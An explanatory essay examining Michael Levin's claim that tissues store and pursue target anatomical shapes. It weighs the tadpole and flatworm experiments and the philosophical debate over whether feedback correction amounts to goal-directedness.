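# Michael Levin on target morphology: goal-directedness without a brain

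## What does Levin mean by a goal without a brain?

Target morphology is the anatomical shape at which an embryo stops developing or an injured animal stops regrowing. The idea is central to the work of Michael Levin, a biologist at Tufts University, who argues that groups of cells pursue such shapes as goals and did so long before brains evolved. He uses "goal" roughly as an engineer would when describing a thermostat. His argument is partly biological, about the physical state that guides the cells, and partly philosophical, about which systems deserve words like "goal" and "agent". Levin (2022) points out in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* that a biologist can test the hypotheses about cells without accepting the framework about minds.

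Salamanders are the standard example. A salamander regrows a hand if it loses a forelimb at the wrist, and the upper arm, forearm and hand if it loses the limb at the shoulder. In both cases, rapid growth stops once the limb is complete. Biologists who don't use Levin's vocabulary describe the same thing. *Modeling proximalisation in axolotl limb regeneration*, a paper on a Mexican salamander, explains that mature cells near the wound lose their specialised character and form a blastema, a mass of dividing cells that replaces only the lost tissue. In *The cellular logic of limb regeneration*, Cherubino and McCusker (2026) list among the open questions why the cells rebuild the missing part and not a whole second limb.

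Morphogenesis is the process by which cells build the shape of a body or organ. In the salamander, it can start from different stumps and still produce the same shape. Pezzulo and Levin (2015), in *Re-Membering the Body*, define target morphology as the state toward which remodelling proceeds and which, once reached, makes the cells stop dividing and rearranging. Read strictly, this definition requires no stored plan, because a tissue would have a target morphology even if growth simply ran down at that point. Levin makes the stronger claim that cells hold some record of the finished shape and work to reduce the difference between it and the current shape. He calls the result anatomical homeostasis, meaning that the body restores its shape after injury much as a heating system restores a temperature.

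He also pictures growth as movement through morphospace, an abstract space in which each point is a possible anatomy. The route can vary. In a frog embryo, the leg begins as a paddle, and the cells between the future toes die. When experimenters induced frogs to regrow legs, the toes sprouted from a central core instead, but the leg still ended up looking normal.

### Sense, compare, act, stop

The mechanism Levin has in mind is a control loop. Levin (2019), in *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”*, presents it as a cycle of test, operate, test and exit:

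1. Sense the present state.
2. Compare it with the setpoint, the state that the system acts to restore. The difference is the error.
3. Act in a way that reduces the error.
4. Sense again, and stop when the error falls below some tolerance.

The tolerance matters because no biological setpoint is exact. Levin notes that real setpoints are ranges of acceptable states and not single points.

A made-up example shows the advantage of the loop. Suppose an organ should end at position 0 and normally starts at position 10. A fixed rule could move it 10 to the left. That works when the organ starts at 10, but if it starts at 14, it ends up 4 away from the target, and the rule includes no check that would detect the error. The alternative is to halve the remaining distance at every step and stop within 0.5 of the target.

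| Steps taken | Distance left, starting at 10 | Distance left, starting at 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 14 |
| 1 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

From both starting positions, the organ ends within the tolerance after five steps. If someone pushes it 6 to the right after its second step, from 2.5 to 8.5, five more halvings bring it to 0.27. The fixed rule would leave it 6 off target. If only the setpoint changes, from 0 to 3, the same halving rule brings the organ close to 3.

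Levin most wants to exploit that last property. If tissue works this way, a doctor could alter the setpoint and let the cells do the building. In Craig's interview *Michael Levin*, Levin describes his group's work as finding ways to communicate anatomical goals to cells. His best-known experiments take this approach, with tadpoles whose facial organs start in the wrong places and flatworms that go on regrowing two heads after a brief treatment.

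Feedback can also make an organ overshoot its target or move further away from it. If each step removes a fraction k of the error, it multiplies the error by (1 − k), so k = 0.5 gives the halving rule. With k = 1.5, the organ overshoots, from 10 to −5 to 2.5 to −1.25, but still settles. With k above 2, each step increases the error, and the organ swings further and further from its target. Levin reports that the displaced organs in the tadpoles sometimes overshoot and come back a little, as you would expect from a loop with a high k, though other mechanisms could also produce an overshoot.

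### From torpedoes to tissue

The loop is an old idea. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow used it in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) to make the notion of purpose respectable again. The historian of science Andrew Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces their essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals.

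Rosenblueth and colleagues restricted "teleological", the traditional word for purpose-driven, to behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the margin of error at each moment guides what happens next. A torpedo that seeks its target qualifies. A clock's maker had a purpose, but the clock doesn't qualify because its own movement doesn't tend toward a final condition. They also discuss a snake whose strike is too fast for visual correction once it has begun, so the strike works like the "move 10 left" rule. They describe runaway correction too, in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

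Teleology had fallen out of favour chiefly because it seemed to need causes that lie in the future. A feedback loop doesn't need them, because the error that drives it exists in the present. Rosenblueth and colleagues could therefore say that teleology, in their sense, is compatible with determinism.

Unlike the ship a torpedo tracks, a salamander's missing hand gives off no signals. If a comparison takes place in the stump, the body must hold the reference for it somewhere. In 2015, Pezzulo and Levin asked whether cells follow an algorithm that minimises deviation from a target morphology, "in the cybernetic sense of error-correction", and proposed that tissue stores the target as a kind of memory. Their paper includes a simulation in which identical cells, each sensing chemical signals from the others, sort themselves into a simple body with a head and a tail. The modellers wrote the target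 into the cells beforehand, so the simulation shows that a stored target would be enough to organise a body, but not whether real tissue contains one.

### Where tissue might keep a setpoint

Levin's candidate is electrical. Every cell maintains a voltage across its outer membrane, because ion channels and pumps (proteins that sit in the membrane) keep different amounts of potassium, sodium, chloride and hydrogen ions on the two sides. Neurons are only the best-known example. Neighbouring cells can also share their electrical state through gap junctions, channels that let current and small molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell to the inside of the next (Levin 2023, *Bioelectric networks*). A patch of tissue can therefore carry a bioelectric pattern, a distribution of higher and lower resting voltages across its cells. In non-neural tissue this pattern changes over minutes or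 hours, whereas a neuron's voltage changes in milliseconds. Voltage influences which genes a cell switches on and whether the cell divides, migrates or specialises.

Many ion channels and gap junctions in such a network open or close according to the voltage, so the voltage acts on the same channels that set it. With the right feedback, the circuit can store a memory by settling into one of several stable states and staying there after the trigger has gone, much as an electronic flip-flop stores a bit. Two cells with identical genes and proteins can then hold different voltages. Levin likens the stable states of a whole tissue to the attractors of an artificial neural network, which are states the network tends to return to from many starting points. Some networks use attractors to recover an entire stored pattern from a fragment of it. In the analogy, the stump is the fragment and the limb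 is the pattern. This is a good reason to think that cells could store a target electrically, but experiments are needed to show that they do.

The best-understood memory in the salamander limb is chemical. Otsuki, Plattner and colleagues (2025), in *Molecular basis of positional memory in limb regeneration*, found that cells on the rear side of an axolotl limb keep making a protein called Hand2 from development onward. After amputation, Hand2 primes those cells to produce a signal, Shh, which in turn promotes Hand2 during regrowth. Shh shuts off when regrowth ends but Hand2 persists, so the loop preserves the cells' identity as rear cells.

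Cherubino and McCusker describe experiments on the other axis by a group at Okayama University. Blastemas without cells from the top or the bottom of the limb failed to regenerate properly. Supplying the missing side's signalling molecule restored both Shh and the ability to regrow limb structures. The experiments show that these cells remember their own position in the limb. No cell in the account stores a plan of the whole limb, and it is fair to ask Levin whether many remembered positions, and the exchanges between them, amount to a stored target. His idea does not require the mechanism to be electrical. Levin and Resnik (2026) say in *Mind Everywhere* that bioelectricity is a convenient system for demonstrating the idea, but not the only one to which it applies.

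### Goal, agent, intelligence

By 2022 Levin had extended his proposal about tissue into a general framework, TAME (Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere). Its central rule is that experiment, not philosophical argument, should decide how much agency to ascribe to a system. Levin arranges systems along an axis of "persuadability", according to the most efficient way of changing what they do. Changing what a clock does requires reworking its hardware, while a thermostat can be controlled by changing its setpoint, without knowing how the heating works. A dog responds to rewards, and a person can sometimes be persuaded by an argument. Levin does not describe a thermos flask as "knowing" whether to keep its contents hot or cold, because a theory of thermos cognition would add no predictions to those of thermodynamics.

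Levin and Resnik give the most careful definitions. Resnik is a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health.

- A goal is an outcome, event or situation that an agent promotes. Their examples include a temperature setting, a specific shape, reproduction and profit. The agent need not succeed: an embryo that miscarries still had the goal of forming a child.
- An agent is a system with the capacity to promote its goals. It need not be conscious or even alive, so viruses, corporations and computer programs can count.
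- Intelligence is the capacity to achieve a goal by different means. This comes from the psychologist William James, whose formula Levin quotes as "fixed ends with varying means".

The definitions of "goal" and "agent" here depend on each other and would be circular without a practical test. Levin and Resnik write that a system has a goal whenever tools such as control theory or behavioural science give good prediction and control of it. They look in particular at how much an experimenter achieves for the effort put in. In one of their cases, a 24-hour stimulus set off a year and a half of regrowth in a vertebrate leg. A large effect from a small trigger cannot be sufficient for a goal, since a spark in dry grass also produces one, but the leg, unlike the fire, grows toward a particular shape.

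On this account, intelligence comes in degrees and requires at least persistence and plasticity. Persistence means continuing toward an end despite disturbance. Plasticity means reaching it from different starting points, and Levin and Resnik add that the goal should be open to change. The halving rule, with its adjustable setpoint, has both properties, and so does a thermostat. Levin and Resnik accept that a thermostat is therefore an agent, while a lump of granite or a diamond is not.

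Beyond the minimum, they list more than twenty characteristics, including learning, planning, language and moral agency, and a system may have some without the others. One is being able to reach the same end in several ways. For example, a newt's kidney tubule is normally a ring of eight to ten cells, but when experimenters made the cells enormous, a single cell bent around itself and formed a tubule with the correct opening. A thermostat with one furnace and one switch has only one way to reach its set temperature.

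Levin and Resnik acknowledge that, under these definitions, detecting agency depends on the observer. Saying that limb cells have a goal partly means that biologists get better results when they treat the cells as having one. The philosophical objections begin with the question of whether that is enough for a goal in any fuller sense.

### The size of a goal

If thermostats, limbs and people all have goals, we need a way to distinguish between them, and in 2019 Levin proposed the cognitive light cone. It is a region on a diagram with space on one axis, time on the other and the system at the centre. The region extends to the most distant events that the system can measure and tries to regulate. The name comes from relativity, where a light cone bounds the events that can affect an observer or that the observer can affect. A tick's region covers only its immediate surroundings, with little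 memory or anticipation. A dog has a longer memory, but it can't care about what will happen in two weeks' time several miles away. Humans make plans that extend beyond their own lifetimes.

The 2022 version emphasizes goals more. Levin specifies that the cone represents the scale of the states a system works to bring about, not how far it can see or reach. A telescope that records distant galaxies would still have no cone if it had no goals.

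In the salamander, the measure distinguishes a cell from a limb. A single cell regulates local quantities such as its own acidity. The length of a forearm is not a property of any one cell, so if anything regulates it, the group of cells does. Levin attributes this increase in scale to gap junctions. Once cells share their internal state through them, the group can sense a wider region, hold a more complex setpoint and act on a whole organ. He sees cancer as the reverse process, in which a cell that loses its electrical connections returns to goals the size of one cell and treats the rest of the body as its environment.

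So far, the cone is more a way to compare systems than a measurement. Levin calls it semi-quantitative and concedes that identifying an unfamiliar system's goals takes hard experimental work.

### What Levin does not claim

Levin does not claim that cells are conscious. The 2015 paper posits "no conscious awareness", and Levin and Resnik set aside the question of why any physical process comes with experience. They also do not say that cells deliberate. Conscious, deliberate action belongs to the most advanced forms of goal pursuit, and a blastema needs only the most basic form. They expect no conflict with molecular biology, since some physical mechanism will produce whatever a tissue does. But they object that explaining the mechanism after the fact is a poor guide to what the tissue could do next.

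Levin and Resnik also deny that all matter has some degree of intelligence, and they include the granite to make that point. But in 2022 Levin wrote that "a kind of minimal goal-directedness permeates all of physics", and cited the idea in support of a continuous progression from physics to minds. That claim seems to apply to granite too. The two positions might be compatible if physics supplies some faint ingredient of goal-directedness but only systems with persistence and plasticity have goals, though Levin and Resnik do not spell this out. Their 2026 position is narrower and easier to test.

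## Do the experiments show that tissue stores a target shape?

Tissue could correct errors, bringing a misshapen organ closer to normal, without storing a target that an experimenter can rewrite while the body and genome stay the same, so the two claims need separate evidence. A ball in a bowl rolls back to the bottom from wherever you push it, but the bowl holds no record of where the ball should go. To show that tissue holds such a record, an experimenter has to change the record, leave everything else alone, and find that tissue that looks the same later builds something different. Levin's tadpole experiments provide evidence about error correction, and his flatworm experiments provide evidence about a rewritable target.

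### Tadpoles with misplaced faces

In 2012, Vandenberg, Adams and Levin interfered with a proton pump in embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. This changed the voltage across cell membranes, the acidity of the tissue and the pattern of gene activity, and the tadpoles developed a wide range of facial defects. The group measured the faces repeatedly as the animals grew. Misshapen jaws and gill arches moved back toward their normal shape and position before metamorphosis, when tadpoles remodel their heads anyway, but other defects remained.

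Pinet, Deolankar and colleagues, from a neighbouring laboratory at Tufts, followed this up with more kinds of damage in *Adaptive correction of craniofacial defects in pre-metamorphic Xenopus laevis tadpoles* (2019). They exposed embryos to ethanol or to one of two drugs, thioridazine and ICI 118,551. They injected a fourth group with a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that interferes with a chosen gene, to hinder cartilage formation. They scored the facial cartilage at stage 45, when tadpoles start to feed, and again at stage 49, shortly before metamorphosis.

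| Treatment | Cartilage at stage 45 | Cartilage at stage 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Thioridazine | over 60% severely malformed | 13% severely malformed |
| Ethanol | 24% severely malformed | 12% severely malformed |
| Morpholino | about 80% malformed | 43% malformed |
| ICI 118,551 | at least 90% severely malformed | at least 90% severely malformed |

The thioridazine group, 76 tadpoles measured against 120 controls, recovered best. By the end, the researchers could no longer distinguish the angle of the mouth corners from normal. The nostrils began more than 10° out of place and ended within 3°. The eyes recovered less fully. Their ratio of length to width differed from normal by about 0.2 at first and by 0.06 or 0.07 at the end. In one animal, only one of two misshapen eyes recovered. In the morpholino group, one corner of the mouth moved closer to normal while the other moved further away.

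Pinet and colleagues suggested that ICI 118,551 was an exception because much of the cartilage was missing, and tadpoles at this age can reshape cartilage but can't make more. That can't be the whole explanation. Jones, Fonticella and McLaughlin (2025), in *Identification and Characterization of Static Craniofacial Defects in Pre-Metamorphic Xenopus laevis Tadpoles*, compared thioridazine with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. At stage 45 the two drugs had displaced the ceratohyal, one of the main facial cartilages, by similar amounts. By stage 49 the thioridazine tadpoles had corrected its angle, but the ivermectin tadpoles had got worse. Part of the lower jaw deteriorated in every ivermectin animal, and their eyes, which had a normal shape at stage 45, later became abnormal.

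If a stored face were guiding the tissue, similar errors should have led to similar corrections. Ivermectin does change membrane voltage in flatworms, so a defender of Levin could reply that it damages the loop itself. But the 2012 treatment also changed membrane voltage, and many of those defects corrected themselves. Jones and colleagues found other differences that might matter. The facial nerves were arranged differently in each group, and genes for enzymes that break down and remodel tissue became more active only in the tadpoles that recovered.

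Tadpoles correct facial errors, within limits, but they could do this without the tissue containing a map of the face. Pinet and colleagues note that even untreated tadpoles become more alike as metamorphosis approaches, and Jones and colleagues suggest that neighbouring cartilages may push on each other as they grow. Parts that adjust to their neighbours could form a normal face without any record of the whole. None of the experiments tried to give the tadpoles a different target face.

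### Flatworms with two heads

Planarians are freshwater flatworms that can regrow from a piece as small as 1/279th of the body. If you cut one in half, cells that were next to each other before the cut build different ends of the body, a tail on the front piece and a head on the rear piece. Durant, Lobo and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* that cells at the wound need information from the rest of their fragment.

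Levin's laboratory tried disrupting that information in experiments published in 2010. The group cut *Dugesia japonica* worms into fragments, soaked them briefly in octanol, which blocks gap junctions, and let them regrow in ordinary water. Many grew a second head where the tail should have been. Cutting the nerve cords as well could produce a third or even a fourth head. Emmons-Bell, Durant and colleagues (2015), in *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies*, report that octanol is undetectable within hours of rinsing and leaves the worm's DNA sequence unchanged. Yet the two-headed worms kept regrowing with two heads through further rounds of cutting, without any more octanol.

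A rewritten target could explain this result, but so could the change in the body. The middle of a two-headed worm lies between two heads, so its tissue may carry head-like signals at both ends. Each wound could then grow a head in response to the signals next to it.

The normal-looking worms are Levin's strongest evidence because they avoid this problem. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients* (2017), Durant, Morokuma and colleagues found that octanol produced two-headed and normal-looking worms in a constant ratio. The Allen Institute puts the figures at 25% with two heads and 72% with one. The researchers at first assumed that the one-headed worms had escaped the drug's effects. But when they cut those worms again in plain water, the pieces produced two-headed and one-headed worms in the same ratio as before.

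Something in the normal-looking worms had therefore changed and stayed changed. According to a passage quoted in The Scientist's *flatworms synapses steer body shape*, they matched untreated worms in tissue structure, the activity of key head-tail genes and the distribution of stem cells. Their pattern of resting voltages was different. When Durant and colleagues changed the voltages back, the worms went back to regenerating one head.

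Whether octanol had given these worms a new setpoint is less clear. The possibilities lead to different results when someone cuts the normal-looking worms.

| What octanol did to the normal-looking worms | Share with two heads after the next cut |
|---|---|
| Nothing | none |
| Gave them all a firm two-headed target | nearly all |
| Gave a quarter of them a firm two-headed target | about 25%, then almost none from the remaining one-headed worms |
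| Left them all able to go either way | about 25%, and about 25% again each time |

The observed ratio rules out the top two rows. The bottom row is closest to how Durant and colleagues interpret their results, but it fits a destabilised circuit at least as well as a new setpoint. These worms behave like a thermostat with a loose dial that settles at 20° three times out of four and at 25° otherwise. Durant's thesis, *The Biophysical Regulation of Target Morphology in the Planarian Flatworm*, uses the term "multistable anatomical targets", meaning that the same circuit can settle into more than one state.

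Two-headed worms keep producing two-headed worms, while the normal-looking ones sometimes switch. If each cut carried an independent one-in-four chance of switching, about 32% of lineages would still have one head after four cuts (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75). The stable state is the one with the visibly different body, so anatomy might help keep it stable. The normal-looking worms carry a lasting effect of the treatment that makes a second head possible but doesn't specify one.

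### Borrowed heads that didn't last

Levin's group also used octanol on *Girardia dorotocephala*, a flatworm with a pointed head and two long ear-like flaps. Emmons-Bell and colleagues cut pieces from just in front of the tail, soaked them in octanol for three days and let them regrow in water for seven. Of more than 243 pieces, some regrew the normal head, but others grew rounded heads, triangular heads, or heads with thick necks and cat-like flaps. These resembled the heads of three other species, *Schmidtea mediterranea*, *D. japonica* and *Polycelis felina*.

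The controls were good. Pieces regrowing in water always made the normal head, as did pieces soaked in hexanol, an alcohol similar to octanol but poor at blocking gap junctions. Octanol had no visible effect on intact worms. The resemblance to other species is less certain. Emmons-Bell and colleagues measured it with Procrustes distance, which compares the outlines of two shapes after removing differences in size and orientation, so a distance of zero means the shapes are identical.

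| Induced head | Distance from the species it resembles | Distance from intact *G. dorotocephala* | Distance from *G. dorotocephala* regrown in water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thick-necked | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Triangular | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Rounded | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |

The thick-necked heads are a striking match, though the comparison involved only five of them and six real *P. felina*. The researchers emphasised the comparison with intact worms, which shows all three types of induced head to be closer to the other species than to their own. But worms that had regrown their heads in water for ten days are a fairer control, because their heads are the same age. Compared with those worms, the triangular heads are no closer to the other species than to their own, and the rounded heads are very slightly further from it. Other evidence supports the resemblance in the rounded and triangular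 cases, since the brains and the distribution of stem cells also shifted toward those of the other species, in groups of four to eight worms.

The new head shapes weren't permanent. Triangular heads were indistinguishable from the native shape by day 30, roughly the time a planarian takes to replace all its cells. Rounded heads were becoming triangular by day 17 and still looked more triangular than native at day 30. The worms had already finished regenerating and nobody had injured them again, so these changes are good evidence of error correction. Because the original target seems to have survived, the changes do little to show that it was rewritten.

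Voltage followed a similar course. Ten days after treatment, the worms had more regions of differing voltage than controls did, and the number fell to normal as the heads recovered. The increase appeared across the different head types, so you can't predict which head a worm will grow from the number of regions.

Emmons-Bell and colleagues also built a computer model that produced all four head shapes. Fixed cells in the model give off a substance that repels mobile cells. When the researchers switched off some of the fixed cells, the mobile cells escaped through the gaps and pushed the edge of the head outward. Different gaps produced different head shapes. The researchers had to choose which cells to switch off and how stiff to make the edge, but they didn't have to store a head shape in the cells.

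### A body plan without a stored picture

Most planarian biologists explain the head-tail axis through Wnt signalling, a chemical system found throughout the animal kingdom. Wnt proteins activate a molecule called β-catenin inside cells, and high activity favours a tail. In experiments summarised by Durant, Lobo and colleagues, reducing β-catenin produced worms with two heads, or with heads around the edge of the body. Removing either APC-1 or axin, proteins that restrain β-catenin, produced worms with two tails. Biologists can therefore produce a two-headed worm, Levin's most famous result, by changing one chemical pathway.

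Peter Reddien's laboratory at MIT has found that muscle cells in different parts of a planarian switch on different combinations of position-related genes, which give local instructions to the stem cells' descendants. After an amputation, the muscle near the wound changes its combination to suit the new end of the body. The worm has a map of sorts, spread over cells that each carry information about only their own region, much like the salamander cells that retain information about which side of the limb they belong to.

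Atabay and colleagues, also in Reddien's laboratory, showed in 2018 that genetically normal planarians given extra eyes by surgery keep them as new cells replace old ones. The team's explanation is that future eye cells form over a broad area, move toward a target zone and join an eye if they come across one. An extra eye survives because it keeps capturing new cells, so the number of eyes stays stable without any cell needing a record of what the number should be.

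Much of the flatworm evidence fits both accounts. Octanol blocks the passage of small molecules between cells as well as electric current, so its effects don't show that the lost information was electrical. Two-headed worms might keep both heads because of their voltages or because of the genes active in their muscle. Heads that grew in another species' shape could revert because an electrical target survived or because the muscle cells still carried their original instructions.

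Electrical interventions give Levin stronger evidence. *Modeling Planarian Regeneration* (Lobo, Beane and Levin, 2012) reports that a weak electric field across a trunk fragment can produce two heads, and a stronger one can reverse the positions of head and tail. Ivermectin, which makes the inside of planarian cells less negative, leads to two heads, while SCH-28080, which makes it more negative, leads to none. Voltage clearly influences whether a head or a tail forms. But it could do so by acting on Wnt signalling, and it could help set the pattern without being where the body stores it.

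The normal-looking worms are harder for the Wnt account to explain, because their key head-tail genes seemed normal before the second cut. The difference could still lie in other genes, in how the same genes respond to a wound, or in the nerves. Pietak, Bischof and colleagues (2019), working with Levin, modelled the planarian axis, tested the model's predictions, and concluded that the nervous system helps instruct head-tail patterning. A trunk fragment has no brain, but it has nerve cords, and their orientation might preserve information that a check of muscle genes or stem cells would miss.

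### Which experiment would separate the accounts?

An experimenter could take normal-looking worms after octanol treatment, measure their voltages and the activity of their position-related genes, and then restore only the voltages. They would then remove the drug, wait, confirm that gene activity hadn't changed, and cut the worms in plain water. The voltage pattern would be the likely record of the target shape if no worms grew two heads, but the record would have to be somewhere else if a quarter still did. The reverse experiment would correct gene activity and leave the altered voltages in place.

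The reversal by Durant and colleagues is strong evidence that voltage can control the outcome. But SCH-28080 suppresses heads in ordinary trunk fragments, so a drug of that kind could remove an unwanted head by acting at the wound, whatever the worm had stored. To show that voltage is the memory, researchers need to correct it well before the cut and find that the correction lasts after the drug is gone.

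So far, the treatments have selected among a few forms that planarians can already build: a head or a tail at each end, and a handful of head types. A switch can select among existing programmes without containing a description of any of them. A more demanding test would be to specify an intermediate or entirely new pattern in advance. If the worm then built that pattern and restored it after injury, the case for a stored target would be much stronger.

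In a related thought experiment proposed by Durant, Lobo and colleagues, researchers kill half the stem cells in a round-headed worm, replace them with stem cells from a species with a different head shape, let the two populations mix and cut off the head. The group wrote in 2016 that no existing model could predict which head would grow, or whether growth would stop. A head matching the host would suggest that the surrounding tissue sets the shape, whether through voltage, muscle or nerves. A blend of the two shapes would suggest that the stem cells carry information about shape.

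All the octanol results described above come from Levin's own laboratory. The tadpole follow-ups come from a different group, but it is in the same department at Tufts, and Pinet was also an author of the borrowed-heads paper. A laboratory with no connection to Tufts could add a good deal to the evidence by repeating the second cut of the normal-looking worms.

Even a successful repeat would leave open how voltages represent anatomy. In *Looking for keys in model organisms* (2026), the philosopher Wiktor Rorot argues that researchers have so far mapped bioelectric activity onto informational states only in outline, with placeholders to fill in later. He compares such an incomplete mapping to the legend of an underground map that leaves out one of the lines. With a complete mapping, a biologist could tell which voltage patterns correspond to which anatomies, including patterns that nobody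 had tried yet. Emmons-Bell and colleagues similarly acknowledged in 2015 that methods for reading such patterns from electrical measurements did not yet exist.

Rorot thinks the flatworm research is better supported than comparable claims about "plant neurobiology", because Levin's group intervenes on the signals and observes what happens. But he worries about assigning a function to one structure too soon. The same structure may have several functions, and other parts may contribute without anyone noticing because they are always present. In a planarian, the voltage that supposedly stores the body plan also depends on the cell's metabolism, and every fragment that regrows contains muscle and nerves.

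## Is correcting an error the same as pursuing a goal?

A ball in a bowl of syrup and a heating system can obey the same equation:

dx/dt = −k(x − x*)

Here x is the present state (the ball's position or the room's temperature), x* is the state at which change stops, and k sets how quickly the gap closes. From a starting state x₀, the solution is x(t) = x* + (x₀ − x*)e^(−kt). With k = 0.5 per minute, a gap of 10 shrinks to about 1.4 in four minutes, whether the units are centimetres or degrees.

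The causes are different. In the bowl, the wall pushes the ball harder the further it is from the bottom, and the syrup slows it so that it doesn't roll past. In the heating system, a sensor measures the temperature and a controller adjusts the heater. But someone who recorded only x over time could work out k and x* exactly and still not know which system produced the data.

Even reliably returning to a state therefore doesn't show that a system has a goal. The ball even has persistence and most of what plasticity requires, since it heads for the bottom after every push and gets there from anywhere in the bowl. It seems to lack the other thing Levin and Resnik include under plasticity, a goal that is open to change.

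### What to change and what to leave alone

In the heating system, x* is a setting on a dial. If you turn the dial from 18° to 21°, the same heater and sensor take the room to 21°. No part of the bowl corresponds to the dial, because the wall that pushes the ball also fixes where it settles. If you slide the whole bowl 3 cm to the right, the ball will settle the same distance to the right, but you will have moved the machinery itself rather than changed a separate record that controls it.

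Falsifying the measurement distinguishes the two systems more clearly. If you put a lamp beside the sensor so that the sensor reads 2° too high, the equation becomes dx/dt = −k(x + 2 − x*), and the room settles 2° below the setting. You can't do this to the ball, because nothing in the bowl measures the ball's position.

The philosopher Fred Adams makes a similar demand of minds, holding that real cognition requires internal states that can be false. *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* (Chis-Ciure and Levin, 2025) replies that tissue has such states in a basic form. Its main example is the normal-looking flatworm from the octanol experiments, whose voltage pattern Chis-Ciure and Levin interpret as a record of two heads that the worm doesn't yet have. That interpretation is too definite, because only about a quarter of those worms grow two heads when next cut.

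Salamanders offer a closer parallel to the lamp. Retinoic acid, a chemical relative of vitamin A, can make a limb cut at the wrist regrow as if the cut had been near the shoulder, with an extra upper arm and forearm before the hand. This looks like a control loop working from a false reading, but it would also happen if each cell followed a local rule, "build whatever comes next", and the drug changed the cells' starting point. The cells would then need a reading of their position but no stored picture of a finished limb.

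### Whose goal is it?

Levin and Resnik would exclude the ball for a different reason. Their practical test is whether goal-based tools improve prediction and control, and mechanics already predicts everything the ball does. They find the word "goal" useful when an engineer, or a parasite, can leave part of a job to the system without managing each step.

This is close to the view of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote an essay with Levin in 2020. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, set out Dennett's three ways of predicting a system. The physical stance uses physical facts, the design stance uses what the system is for, and the intentional stance treats the system as having beliefs and desires. You would take the intentional stance toward a chess computer, assuming that it wants to win, because predicting its moves from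 its circuits would be hopeless. In Dennett's view, successful prediction justifies talking about a system this way.

But Levin and Resnik accept that the tools' success depends partly on the observer. Someone who could simulate every transistor would gain nothing by supposing that the computer wants to win, even though the computer would be the same. If the tools' success created the goal, salamander limbs would have had no goals until engineers invented control theory. Levin and Resnik could say instead that a goal exists when such tools *would* work, whether or not anyone has them. That is more plausible, but it makes the goal depend on a fact about the limb, which is that it contains something an experimenter can reset to change where growth stops. The engineer's success is then only evidence that the goal exists.

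Even a real setpoint can be someone else's goal, as the 21° on a thermostat is the householder's. Watson (2023) holds that a goal-directed system does more than correct errors, because it gives up short-term gains for long-term ones. A ball on a slope can't do this, so it stays behind a small ridge that separates it from the bottom. Watson adds that the ability can belong to the whole system, not just to its parts or its designer, when it draws on knowledge that the system acquired through experience. To meet that standard, a regrowing limb would have to move away from its target to get round an obstacle, and its ability to do so would have to come from changes that experience had made in the tissue. Levin and Resnik include delayed gratification in their list of characteristics but don't require it.

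The philosopher Gunnar Babcock and the biologist Daniel McShea attribute the direction of a thing's movement to a field outside it. Bourrat and Barron explain that a field is something physical that fills a region and has a measurable quantity, such as strength, at every location in it. When a bacterium swims up a sugar gradient, for example, the gradient surrounds it and can guide it back wherever it strays. In a limb, the field might be a chemical or electrical pattern that lies outside each cell but inside the animal.

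Levin and Resnik welcome explanations that use fields but object that fields aren't enough by themselves, because cells have to interpret them in the light of past experience and preferred future states. The field is indeed only part of the explanation, since two cells with different receptors can move in opposite directions along the same gradient. But the difference in receptors is enough to explain why the cells move differently, so their movement doesn't show that either has a preferred future state.

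### Would it survive on its own?

Bourrat and Barron ask which systems are candidates for having goals, not which ones actually have them. They propose a thought experiment in which a system is isolated and moved elsewhere in its normal environment, and ask whether it could maintain itself and reproduce there. A free-living cell passes, as do most animals and many insect colonies (beekeepers routinely move hives). A human gene fails because the cell can copy it only if it sits in the right place among the copying machinery. Most tissues and organs fail too. A skin graft, for instance, dies unless it connects to a blood supply.

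A flatworm fragment passes this test because in pond water it regrows into a complete worm, which can feed and reproduce. Bourrat and Barron acknowledge that planarian tissue survives rearrangement and grafting unusually well. A salamander's limb stump would die in the pond, and if a surgeon moved it to the animal's back, it would still need blood vessels, so it fails. By this test, any goal belongs to the salamander, and ascribing it to the limb would be what Bourrat and Barron call a metonymic fallacy, which mistakes a property of the whole for a property of the part.

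Levin and Resnik would reject the test, because they don't think an agent has to be alive, let alone able to reproduce. The requirement gives odd results. A mule looks for food even though it can't reproduce, and an accounts department works toward balanced books even though it would collapse outside its company. Bourrat and Barron offer the test as a crude guide and restrict it to the goals of survival and reproduction. The test helps identify who benefits from a new hand, but it can't show where in the body the stump is compared with a complete limb, if it is compared at all. A doctor who wanted to change the setpoint would need to know where that happens.

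Bourrat and Barron also allow goal-based explanations of things that fail their test. "The heart is for pumping blood" is a useful shorthand, though the heart can't live alone. But it can mislead people who forget it is shorthand. Biologists once explained worker bees as servants of the queen, and so overlooked how far the workers collectively control her.

Autonomy theorists, such as the philosopher Alvaro Moreno, go further and hold that real goals require a system whose own existence is at stake. In a living cell, enzymes help to build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. If this activity stops, the cell ceases to exist, so things can go well or badly for the cell itself. A thermostat does not cease to exist when the room gets cold. For related reasons to do with living organisation, Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that artificial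 "agents" are not proper agents.

A hunger striker's goal may conflict with survival, so autonomy theorists can't mean that every goal is about staying alive. They can answer that a system can have goals only because it has something at stake. This is reasonable, but it gives biologists no way to tell which goals a living thing has. A salamander can live with three legs, so biologists can't infer from its existence being at stake whether its body contains a target length for the fourth.

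### Does the word "goal" explain anything?

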